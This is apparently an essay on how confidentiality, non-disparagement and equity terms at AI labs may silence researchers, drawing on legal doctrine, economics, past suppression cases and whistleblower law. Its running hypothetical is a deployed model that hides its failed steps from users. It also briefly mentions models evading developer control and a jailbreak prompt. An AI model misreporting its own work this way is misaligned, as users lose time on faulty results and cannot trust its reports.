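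Rewriting an agreement doesn't necessarily protect a company from a penalty. The SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to fix the agreement's wording. But the rule is narrow, and a lab could comply by adding a sentence that lets former staff talk to the SEC while still forbidding them to criticise the lab anywhere else.

### The defence that staff had accepted the condition

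OpenAI could have argued that employees accepted their units under documents that already required a general release, and that a person who accepts a conditional benefit can't complain about the condition. Courts sometimes enforce even harsh conditions on equity. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), an employee had agreed that IBM could cancel his stock options if he went to work for a competitor within six months of using them. He made more than $900,000 from the options, then joined a competitor within the six months. A federal appeals court sided with IBM and held that the options were not wages under California law.

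Bajorek could read the condition when he accepted the options. OpenAI's staff could read that they would have to sign a "general release", but many would have expected this to mean only a promise not to sue. The founding documents also allowed 60 days to sign, but leavers were given seven. Employees couldn't learn the actual terms from people who had left, because those people had promised to keep them confidential. Recruits therefore couldn't ask for more pay in return for accepting the terms.

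The defence would be much stronger if a lab attached the full text of the promise to the job offer. Recruits could then compare it with what other labs offered, and the baseline would favour the lab. The promise would in effect become a condition of hiring, like the lifetime clause at DeepMind, but with a harsher penalty. Google would have to sue a former employee who broke its clause, whereas a lab that controlled the equity could cancel it and leave the researcher to sue.

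### Severance at Anthropic

Labs can also offer additional money for silence. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where AI safety researchers often write, said that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the agreement. He relied on private information, and he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

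Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic had decided that these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since June 1. People who had already signed were free to say so, and the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

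McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the agreements themselves. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. McCandlish then said he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic later released that former employee from the whole promise but said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

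Severance of this kind usually counts as an offer under Nozick's test, because someone who has no right to a few months' extra pay can turn it down and be no worse off. This makes Anthropic's terms considerably easier to defend than OpenAI's. The company also has an ordinary reason for such terms, since a dismissed employee may give the public a one-sided account that the company may be unable to answer without revealing private details about other staff.

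That reason justifies a promise not to discuss the dismissal, but not a ban on disclosing the promise or on commenting years later on a public safety report.

### Shares that are hard to sell

A lab can pressure former employees by controlling when and how much equity they sell, even if it never threatens to cancel that equity. In at least two tender offers, OpenAI limited former employees to selling $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former employees also usually sold months later than current staff. A separate clause let OpenAI buy out a former employee's units at "fair market value" at any time. This worried people who had filed a tax form valuing each grant at $0 when they received it. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing.

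OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for treating people at competitors differently. Everyone in the same tender offer has to receive certain financial information, and the company had used the process to disclose unannounced deals with Microsoft. That explanation doesn't cover why it gave lower limits to former staff who hadn't joined a competitor.

Critics worried most about the rule requiring sellers to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI". Even someone who had never signed the release might hesitate to write a critical article a month before a sale. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they handle employees' shares.

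That summer a group of senators asked OpenAI to give up its ability to keep critics out of tender offers. OpenAI replied only that it would not cancel vested equity. By then it had told staff that current and former employees would have the same sale limits. Fortune (2024) reports that its sale that December had looser rules. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold shares, about 75 of them up to the limit of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*.

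Under the 2024 rules, former staff still came last if a sale was oversubscribed. Suppose investors want $1 billion of shares, current employees offer $900 million and former employees offer $300 million. The former employees can sell only a third of what they offered, so a former researcher offering $3 million in equity would sell $1 million and wait for the next sale. The rule applies equally to critics and admirers, so it puts much milder pressure on former staff than a rule that lets the company pick the sellers. But it keeps them financially tied to the company for longer.

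### When bad news costs the speaker money

Anyone who holds shares in a lab also loses money if their criticism lowers the price. If news of the hidden failures cut a lab's value by 2 percent, a researcher with $3 million in shares would lose $60,000, and one with $30 million would lose $600,000. Early employees tend to hold the most shares, and they may also know the most about what went wrong.

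The loss is much smaller than the $900,000 in the earlier example, and it can happen without a lab threatening anyone. Current staff face it too, including whoever reviews the paper. But most critics would have little effect on the price, and a researcher who thinks dealing with the fault early will protect the company's value has a financial reason to speak.

Selling the shares removes the conflict of interest. The former employee at METR sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid one with METR's work, but had to wait for a tender offer because OpenAI wouldn't let them donate it. But a researcher who already has an unpublished result can't safely sell before publishing, because the sale could be insider trading if the result is important enough to move the price.

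Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his equity would have begun to vest, and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon gave up unvested equity by leaving early, whereas Kokotajlo refused to promise silence and so risked equity he had already earned. Coxon still had a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

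New staff at Anthropic have no vested shares for their first six months. OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This helps recruits, who no longer lose all their equity if they leave after a few weeks, but it also gives them vested equity to worry about sooner. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith, but someone who leaked to a reporter could not count on that protection.

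Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. Newly listed companies often bar staff from selling shares for about 180 days, which in this case would last until May 2027. After any such ban, former employees can sell on the stock exchange without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, as former Google employees already can. A public company usually has to file its main employee share plans, so recruits can check them for terms that let it cancel vested shares, but severance agreements with ordinary staff generally remain private.

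Once a lab is listed, its share price can also fall within minutes of a damaging paper, whereas a private company's valuation may not change until its next sale of shares. Colleagues with shares would see their savings shrink and know whose paper had caused it. A law against equity conditions wouldn't change that. Labs could reduce the pressure on researchers by letting staff sell some of their shares on a fixed schedule, so that fewer had most of their wealth in the company when they found something it would rather not publish.

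## Harm to people outside the contract

A lab could meet every complaint about pressure by showing recruits the whole confidentiality agreement before they accept the job, paying them generously for signing it and leaving their vested equity alone. The people who use its model still wouldn't know about the failures the agreement keeps secret, and they would have had no part in the deal and no share of the money. Economists call harm to people outside a deal a negative externality, and paying the researcher more does not reduce it here.

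### A $2 million secret that costs users $5 million

Suppose keeping the paper private is worth $2 million to the lab, and publishing it would spare users $5 million in losses from work they wrongly believe the model has finished. The lab pays the researcher $500,000 for silence. For simplicity, the researcher doesn't otherwise care whether the paper appears. The table compares silence with publication, first for these users and then for users who stand to lose only $1 million.

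| Effect of silence | Users lose $5 million | Users lose $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Researcher | +$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Users | −$5 million | −$1 million |
| Total | −$3 million | +$1 million |

In the first case, the lab and the researcher both gain, by $2 million in total, so neither has a reason to reopen the contract. But users lose $5 million, which leaves a net loss of $3 million. If the researcher had held out for $1.9 million, the two would have split their gain differently, but users would have lost just as much.

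Users are unlikely to outbid the lab for the finding, even though it is worth more to them. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, give three reasons why the parties to a non-disclosure agreement are unlikely to take outsiders fully into account. The parties often sign before there is any information to hide, outsiders take no part in the negotiation, and outsiders can't put a price on information they don't know exists. Telling users enough to let them bid wouldn't help much, because once they had heard that the model hides failed steps, they would have no need to buy the finding.

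Defenders of the contract can point out that these users are customers, who could refuse to pay full price for a model whose maker silences its staff. A lab with nothing to hide would then profit from letting its researchers speak. This works only if customers can distinguish open labs from secretive ones, and it is hard for them to tell whether a lab has found no serious faults or has hidden the ones it found.

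In the second case, a law that let the researcher publish anyway would save users $1 million but cost the lab and the researcher $2 million, a net loss of $1 million. A blanket publication right would cover both kinds of finding. Each $5 million finding published because of it would produce a net gain of $3 million, and each $1 million finding a net loss of $1 million, so the right would do more good than harm overall only if more than one in four of the findings were the $5 million kind. A rule that allowed publication of only the $5 million kind would do better whatever the mix.

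Researchers with a right to publish might use it only for findings that matter, but they bear neither the lab's loss nor the users', and they may misjudge both. The lab's $2 million loss is also hard to interpret. If publication would shift those sales to a rival with a more reliable model, the rival's gain offsets much of the loss. But if the paper contains a training recipe, publication could discourage research that would have benefited users later, so somebody has to judge each case individually.

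### The balancing test

Under US contract law, judges do that job through the public policy exception, usually stated as in section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of the law in 1981. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 178, a court won't enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

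The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists the factors a court weighs on each side. The right-hand column below applies them to a lab that asks a court to stop the paper on hidden failures.

| What the court weighs | The paper on hidden failures |
|---|---|
| *For enforcement* | |
| The parties' expectations | The lab paid $500,000 and expected silence |
| What a party would forfeit | The lab could lose its money as well as its secret |
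| Any special public interest in enforcing the term | Strong for the training recipe, weak for the rest |
| *Against enforcement* | |
| The strength of the public policy | Depends on which laws protect users from such faults |
| Whether refusing to enforce would further that policy | Yes, because users would know to check the model's work |
| How serious and deliberate any misconduct was | The lab knew about the fault, but its silence may have been lawful |
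| How closely the misconduct is connected to the term | Closely, since the lab is using the term to hide the fault |

Generous pay and full consent help the lab under this test because they strengthen its expectations and increase what it would forfeit. They can't settle the case, since the other half of the list concerns people who never consented. But the word "clearly" favours the lab when the answer is uncertain. A judge who had to guess both the $2 million and the $5 million might well decide that the difference wasn't clear enough.

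Judges have long been wary of this power. An English court complained in 1824 that public policy is "a very unruly horse". Garfield (1998), in *Promises of Silence*, tried to make it easier for courts to apply. He began with two fairly settled rules, that courts enforce promises to keep trade secrets and that they refuse to enforce promises to conceal crimes. In his view, both rules come from weighing an interest in confidentiality against the public's interest in disclosure.

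For everything in between, Garfield proposed that judges look at other areas of law in which legislators or courts have already made that comparison. For example, someone who tells the truth about a company can't be liable for defamation, which suggests a public policy in favour of true criticism. People can also sue over the publication of private facts, but not when those facts are of legitimate public concern. Such rules carry weight because the people who made them had to consider the public's interest, which "plays no role in the parties' bargaining process".

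This method suits the draft paper fairly well. Trade secret law protects the recipe, so a promise not to reveal it should stand. It probably doesn't protect the general finding, which counts against a contract that hides that finding. A lab could reasonably answer that people routinely use contracts to take on duties the law wouldn't otherwise impose, such as delivering cotton on a Tuesday, so the absence of a duty doesn't show that the public objects to one. Garfield accepted that other areas of law shouldn't automatically decide what people may promise, but he thought a contract is open to question when those areas clearly favor disclosure.

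### A slanting oil well and other cases

The operators of an oil well hired a company to survey it and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well had strayed under a neighbour's land, and the surveyors told the neighbour. When the operators sued over the broken promise, a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972). The court reasoned that public policy encourages people to disclose criminal activity and that enforcing the promise would undermine this policy.

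The operators had much in common with the lab. They had paid for the measurements, they had a clear promise of secrecy, and the outsider couldn't easily have discovered what was happening underground. But the court was dealing with a crime, whereas a model that hides its failed steps may not break any law.

In *Cherne Industries v. Grounds & Associates* (1979), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a former employee who had promised not to compete with the company by disclosing its trade secrets. The court relied on the public interest in letting people make contracts and enforce them in court. It said that any restriction on the defendants' freedom of speech was "tolerable and justified". The information was useful to a competitor, and no outsiders needed it to protect themselves.

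Courts have also enforced promises that protect no trade secret. In *Perricone v. Perricone* (2009), the Connecticut Supreme Court held a woman to a promise, made during her divorce, not to disparage her husband. Wessel (2018) notes that judges are more willing to issue broad preliminary injunctions in such cases than in defamation cases, because they treat the promise as a waiver of the right to speak. A researcher who has signed a non-disparagement clause could therefore be in a weaker position than someone who makes the same criticism without having signed one.

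The hidden-failures paper falls between these cases, in an area where Garfield found very little precedent. He cited a 1996 article whose authors knew of no reported case in which a court had refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement because the employer had no legitimate interest in suppressing information of public concern. The rulings against overbroad agreements don't supply that precedent, because they mostly protect competition.

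Jeffrey Wigand's experience shows that an untested exception may be of little help. Wigand, a former executive of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had promised to keep confidential "any and all information" he acquired through his job. In 1995 the television network CBS cancelled an interview with him because it feared the company would sue it for interfering with the contract. A Kentucky court then issued a temporary order against Wigand that lasted for months, before any judge had reviewed the contract. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after other news organisations had published his account.

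### Judging a contract by the harm it does

Hoffman and Lampmann (2019), in a more recent article, *Hushing Contracts*, would make harm to outsiders the main question. They argue that judges should generally refuse to enforce agreements that conceal sexual misconduct, even when both sides consented freely and after careful thought.

One example is Zelda Perkins, an assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, who agreed in return for £250,000 not to reveal that he had harassed her. She broke the agreement in October 2017, after nineteen years, and many other women then told their stories. Whether or not the payment was fair to her, none of it went to the women who worked with Weinstein during those nineteen years and might have avoided him had they known.

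Hoffman and Lampmann criticise legislators for concentrating on consent. A New York law of 2018 restricts nondisclosure agreements in sexual harassment settlements but allows them if the complainant prefers secrecy, which the law establishes through a 21-day waiting period. The wait protects complainants from signing in haste, but even a longer one would not protect the perpetrator's later victims.

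The strongest argument for secrecy in these cases is that many victims want privacy and might not come forward or settle without it. That hardly applies to an AI lab, because the researcher isn't the victim of the hidden failures and the paper needn't reveal anything personal. On the other hand, sexual assault is a crime and harassment at work is unlawful, so a judge who refuses to help conceal them can point to a well-established public policy. A judge dealing with a fault in an AI model would first have to identify a public policy that justifies refusing.

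Zhai (2020), in *Breaking the Silent Treatment*, argues that where a state has no law specifically on agreements about harassment, its courts should draw on related legislation, including limits on concealing public hazards. A court could take the same approach to a fault in an AI model if it considered the fault a hazard. That would be easy to argue for a model that controls medical equipment, but much harder for one that leaves a spreadsheet half finished.

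### What workers said when states changed the law

Few researchers had measured how much information these agreements hold back until three states changed their laws. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using contracts to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest and also applied to existing agreements. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. All three laws left trade secrets protected.

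Sockin and colleagues studied how reviews then changed on Glassdoor, where workers review their employers anonymously. Within the three states, they measured how much more reviews changed in industries where non-disclosure agreements are common than in other industries. They then subtracted the same difference in states that hadn't changed their laws. They didn't just compare the three states with the rest of the country because these states had also passed other laws against harassment, which might have changed workplaces. Their main comparison covered about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021.

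Ratings fell further where the agreements were more common. They fell by an estimated 0.08 stars or so more in finance, where 70 percent of workers had signed one, than in construction, where 41 percent had. The researchers report a fall of roughly 5 percent for an average industry, or 0.16 stars on a five-star scale. That figure is an extrapolation, because it compares an average industry with one that has no such agreements, and at least 41 percent of workers had signed one in every industry they studied.

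Workers also wrote roughly 8 percent more in their reviews about the disadvantages of their jobs, and no more about the advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 percent, from a base of about 2 percent of reviews. People who left poor ratings became less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they feared retaliation less. The researchers therefore think workers were reporting more of the bad experiences they were already having, rather than that workplaces had got worse. News coverage of the issue accounted for perhaps a quarter of the changes, so some workers may have been responding to publicity rather than to the laws.

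The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the final version of the study, in which ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Ratings of firms in the same labour market also spread further apart. Most of the fall in ratings was at firms that already had low ratings, though a 2022 draft of the study had found more negative reviews at above-average firms too.

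The wider spread supports the economists' argument that silence also harms competitors. When workers at bad firms keep quiet, good firms stand out less and find it harder to recruit. Similarly, a lab whose model reports its failures honestly may find it harder to attract customers, because they can't see that its rivals' models don't report theirs honestly.

Non-disclosure agreements also kept information from investors. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that after states weakened these agreements, the press published more news about the affected companies, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles became more negative and moved share prices more. The effect was concentrated among companies with large workforces and a high media profile, and frontier labs certainly have a high media profile.

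There is some evidence that openness changes how companies behave. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster after states limited non-disclosure agreements. If that result holds up, the agreements had been making workplaces less safe as well as keeping information from workers.

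The same kind of law can harm other outsiders. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) finds that male-dominated startups hired fewer women after states weakened these agreements, apparently because the startups saw a greater legal risk. They also promoted more women but raised less venture capital. The women they didn't hire hadn't signed the agreements either. A lab that couldn't enforce silence might similarly avoid hiring people who seemed likely to publish.

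All these studies concern laws about misconduct at work. None measures the effect of letting employees reveal faults in a product, or the value of the secrecy that companies lost. They show that ordinary agreements keep true and useful information from outsiders, but not whether the outsiders' losses exceed the companies' gains.

### Philip Morris and the nicotine paper

Two well-documented cases involve scientific papers. In 1980 the tobacco company Philip Morris recruited Victor DeNoble, a behavioural scientist. DeNoble later testified in a federal lawsuit that the company had invited him to set up a laboratory to support its work on nicotine analogues, substances chemically similar to nicotine. He and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, as they do for addictive drugs. Both men were bound by confidentiality agreements.

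The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted their paper in 1983, but Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw it. The journal's editor made this public in 1994, as reported in the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Philip Morris then released the two scientists from their agreements, and they testified to Congress that April.

Philip Morris had a real secret to protect in its search for a substitute for nicotine. The finding that rats will work for ordinary nicotine would have been of little use to a rival. It would have been much more useful to people suing cigarette companies, and according to SourceWatch, the company's outside lawyers prepared an analysis of the two scientists' studies. The company promoted DeNoble in August 1983, the same year it stopped his paper, so his own treatment doesn't explain why the silence was harmful.

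Experts told the Deseret News that the paper would have been the first and best of its kind. But other scientists could run similar experiments, and the US surgeon general declared nicotine addictive in 1988 without the paper. So although Philip Morris hid the result for eleven years, it probably delayed public knowledge by at most five. Nobody knows how many smokers would have quit because of a study of rats, but the US had more than 50 million smokers at the time, so even a very small effect would have been important.

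If the evidence of a model's failures were in a lab's internal logs, outsiders could remain unaware of the failures for as long as the lab kept the model in use.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Boots Pharmaceuticals made Synthroid, the leading drug for an underactive thyroid. It financed a study in which Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid with cheaper versions. The company expected its drug to prove superior, according to *Generic form of Synthroid offers new choice*. Dong signed a contract that let the company block publication.

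Dong's team gave 22 women four products in turn, two brands and two generics, and found no significant differences in thyroid function. She sent Boots the results in 1990, and the company spent the next four years attacking the study. Rennie (1997) recounts in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, that the university examined the study and concluded that the researchers had worked rigorously and complied fully with the contract. The researchers had departed from the plan in minor ways, with the company's full knowledge.

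*JAMA* was about to publish the paper in early 1995 when the company used its veto. Boots was selling its drug business at the time to the German chemical company BASF for $1.4 billion, and BASF merged the business with its subsidiary Knoll. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the university's lawyers told Dong that the contract was legal and that the university wouldn't defend her team if the company sued. She withdrew the paper thirteen days before it was due to appear.

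In November 1996, under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and after bad publicity, Knoll agreed to let the paper be published. *JAMA* published it on April 16, 1997. Knoll still rejected its conclusions. An FDA letter records the company's complaints, including that the patients hadn't met the entry criteria and that the researchers hadn't controlled for the effect of food. Some of these criticisms may have had merit, but Knoll could have published them alongside the paper and let doctors judge for themselves.

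| | Nicotine paper | Thyroid paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Philip Morris, the scientists' employer | Boots, sponsor of a university study |
| What the researchers signed | Confidentiality agreements | A contract with a veto over publication |
| What the company withheld | Rats gave themselves nicotine | Cheaper drugs worked as well as Synthroid |
| How long | 11 years after the journal accepted it | About 7 years after Boots received the results |
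| How it came out | The journal's editor revealed the withdrawal | Knoll gave way under pressure from the FDA and the press |

Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to cheaper versions could save the US up to $356 million a year. At that rate, patients and their insurers lost up to $800 million between the planned publication and the actual one. This is an upper limit, because many patients would have stayed with the brand they knew. Most of the money went to the company, so society as a whole didn't lose it. The thyroid case is therefore better evidence that a contract can take money from outsiders than that it can reduce total wealth. Hidden failures in an AI model do cause a net loss, because nobody gains the hours that a user wastes on a faulty result.

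The Daily Bruin (1997) reported that Knoll reached a tentative settlement with a coalition of plaintiffs in August 1997. So outsiders can sometimes recover part of their losses afterwards, but these plaintiffs had no reason to sue while the paper was secret.

*JAMA* concluded that researchers shouldn't sign contracts that give sponsors a veto over publication, according to the Pink Sheet (1997), a trade publication. A university can adopt that policy for all its staff and still find other sponsors, but an individual recruit who refuses such terms at one AI lab has no other frontier lab to join if they all insist on reviewing papers. The public policy exception didn't help Dong either. She might have persuaded a court that the veto was unenforceable, but she would have had to risk a lawsuit from a large company without her university's support.

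### Are the famous cases typical?

Articles about corporate secrecy focus on tobacco and a handful of drugs because the withheld findings turned out to matter. They rarely mention the thousands of company papers that managers blocked because the results were dull, mistaken or useful only to competitors. An estimate of the harm of an average confidentiality agreement based on the nicotine and thyroid papers would therefore be far too high.

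But the record is also missing some harmful cases. Both papers had reached a journal before the company stopped them, so an editor knew they existed. When a lab rejects a draft in its own prepublication review, no journal editor knows about it, and the public may never learn of the case, whatever harm the secrecy does.

The studies of the state laws avoid both problems because they cover ordinary employers rather than a list of scandals. Their results are much less dramatic. A fall of 5 or 6 percent in average ratings suggests that most workers who stay silent have fairly ordinary grievances, and that a smaller number have serious ones.

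In the earlier example, a blanket publication right was justified only if keeping findings secret harmed outsiders in more than a quarter of cases. Nobody knows the share at AI labs, but it is probably much lower than that across all the findings they keep private, since most of what a lab learns is about making its models better or cheaper. The share should be a good deal higher among faults in models that people already use, especially faults that users could guard against if they knew about them. The evidence therefore favours a right limited to findings about such faults.

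### Who speaks for the users

Even if a researcher's silence harms users, it doesn't follow that the researcher should decide what users get to know. Voters choose legislators to balance such interests, but the researcher is unelected, and people who want the lab to keep its secrets can't vote the researcher out. The researcher may also be wrong about the fault or have a grudge against a manager. Legislators can hear from both sides and write a rule that applies to every lab.

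At least sixteen states have passed laws restricting secret settlements, according to Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), and polls suggest wide support for such laws in both parties. Hoffman and Lampmann are less impressed because many of these laws leave large gaps. They prefer to rely on judges, who can reverse a mistaken rule more easily than a gridlocked legislature can. That argument has some force, but a court can take years to produce a rule, and a researcher needs to know before publishing whether the contract is enforceable.

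A bigger problem with the objection is that legislators can't respond to information that contracts keep from them. In the 1990s the insurer U.S. Healthcare forbade its doctors to say anything that might undermine patients' confidence in the company. David Himmelstein, a Harvard professor who had been affiliated with the insurer, co-wrote a journal editorial condemning this rule and the financial incentives that it stopped doctors from discussing. The company soon dropped the rule. State legislators acted only after someone had told the public about such clauses, and by September 1996 sixteen states had banned them.

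Under the public policy exception, too, a judge decides rather than the employee, and the judge relies on legislation wherever possible. The employee's part is to bring the matter into the open, which can't be undone. If a judge later rules that the lab was entitled to its secret, the lab may get damages, but the information can't be made secret again. A delayed paper can still be published, though users can't get back what they lost while they waited.

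A researcher could reduce that risk by asking a court to rule on the contract before publishing, and by filing the paper under seal. This would be slow and expensive, and the researcher would have to challenge the employer openly. A legislature could make such a ruling largely unnecessary by stating in advance which findings no contract may suppress, such as faults in a deployed model that can cause users serious loss. Under Section 178, courts should already follow such a statute without any weighing. Elected representatives would then choose the category, and the researcher would decide only whether to speak about a finding within it.

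## Publishing a finding or reporting it to an authority

Defenders of the lab's contract can accept that a researcher's silence may harm users and still object to the paper. The researcher could tell a regulator in confidence about the hidden failures, and the regulator could make the lab fix the model or warn its customers. On this view, the public interest justifies breaking the confidentiality agreement to inform a regulator, but not to publish a paper.

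### The case for stopping at a confidential report

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, worked out a compromise of this kind in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). A court might excuse an employee who revealed a trade secret to expose wrongdoing, but employees couldn't be sure of that beforehand, so fear of a lawsuit could keep them quiet. Menell wanted a rule that reliably protected people who gave a trade secret, in confidence, to the government or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. The company would lose little, because federal officials commit a crime if they leak a trade secret, and no company has a legitimate interest in hiding lawbreaking from the authorities. Congress put a version of this rule into the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016, before the article appeared in print.

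A confidential report can contain more than a published paper. The researcher could show an official all four parts of the draft, including the training recipe that explains the fault, without revealing any of it to rivals.

An official can also check the claim before anybody acts on it. Suppose the researcher misread the logs because the model had been reporting its failures in a format that the test didn't recognise. The official could find this out by asking the lab. If the paper had already appeared, the lab would have lost customers over a fault that didn't exist, and a correction wouldn't bring all of them back.

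Some findings are dangerous to publish even if they contain no trade secrets. A researcher might discover a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. The public has good reason to care about that fault, but a paper that described it precisely would show readers how to exploit it. This is a strong argument for keeping such details private. It doesn't apply to the paper on hidden failures, because nobody can do much damage by knowing that they should check the model's work.

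### The case for going further

Regulators can do little about legal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. An official might read the report on hidden failures and agree that it was worrying, but have no power to order a warning.

Congress has been slow to provide that power. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The strongest, the SAFE AI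 Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could test a claim like the researcher's themselves, which would considerably weaken the case for publication, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

A regulator with the power to act on a report may still not understand it. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC several times from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was probably a fraud. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992 and had never investigated competently. Two financial magazines printed doubts about his returns in 2001, and that did not stop him either. But their readers could at least decide to keep their money elsewhere, while the complaints to the SEC warned no investors.

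Confidentiality also protects the regulator from criticism. If an official ignores a sealed report, voters don't know that there was anything to ignore.

If the researcher published the paper, engineers at other labs could look for the same fault in their own models, and academics could check whether the test was any good. A report to an authority about one lab wouldn't reach either group. In the thyroid case, pressure from the FDA helped to end the company's veto, but doctors who had to choose between Synthroid and a cheaper drug still needed to see the study.

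A confidential report may therefore be enough when only the lab can fix the problem. If the researcher had found that the model's weights were easy to steal, publishing the finding would have helped thieves without giving customers anything they could act on. Customers can act on the hidden failures, but only if someone tells them.

### Who may tell whom

US law mostly covers only confidential reports, while European and British law sometimes allow people to go public. The table lists four laws in force and one bill.

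| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Suspected lawbreaking | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier lab staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's own rules | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the lab | Labs may not use a contract to prevent these reports |
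| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | AI employees | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | The government or the employer | Staff could not waive their rights |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority; the public under certain conditions | Staff cannot waive their rights |
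| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Workers, including former ones | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer or a regulator; anyone else under stricter conditions | A term that prevents a protected disclosure is void |

The US immunity applies only if the researcher suspects that the lab broke a law. The researcher might suspect this if the lab advertised the model as reliable while knowing about the hidden failures. The researcher could then send the whole draft to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, without being liable under trade secret law.

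Section 1833(b) rules out liability under trade secret law but doesn't mention breach of contract. Oddly, a lab that couldn't bring a trade secret claim over the recipe, its most valuable secret, might still sue for breach of contract over the general finding, which probably isn't a trade secret. A court could well dismiss that claim under the public policy exception, but the researcher would be relying on a judge's discretion, and Menell wanted to remove that uncertainty. An employer that leaves the required notice out of its contracts loses only the chance to recover extra damages and legal fees from the employee under the federal statute.

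SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The hidden failures in the earlier example cost users $5 million, far below the damage threshold. A researcher who studies ordinary reliability might not be a covered employee either. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The researcher would probably do better under California's older whistleblower statute, which protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency.

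The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. A report that the model hides failed steps while controlling hospital equipment should qualify, but one that it leaves spreadsheets half finished probably wouldn't. The bill would protect a report to the authorities but not a published paper.

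In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote, but Congress had enacted neither version when they wrote in late August. They add that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections.

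Employee protections have had a lower profile in the debate over the newer bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties among the contents of the SAFE AI Act. It doesn't mention protection for staff who speak up, though the bill itself may include it. Even some campaigners treat the subject as secondary. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserve attention, not among their minimum demands.

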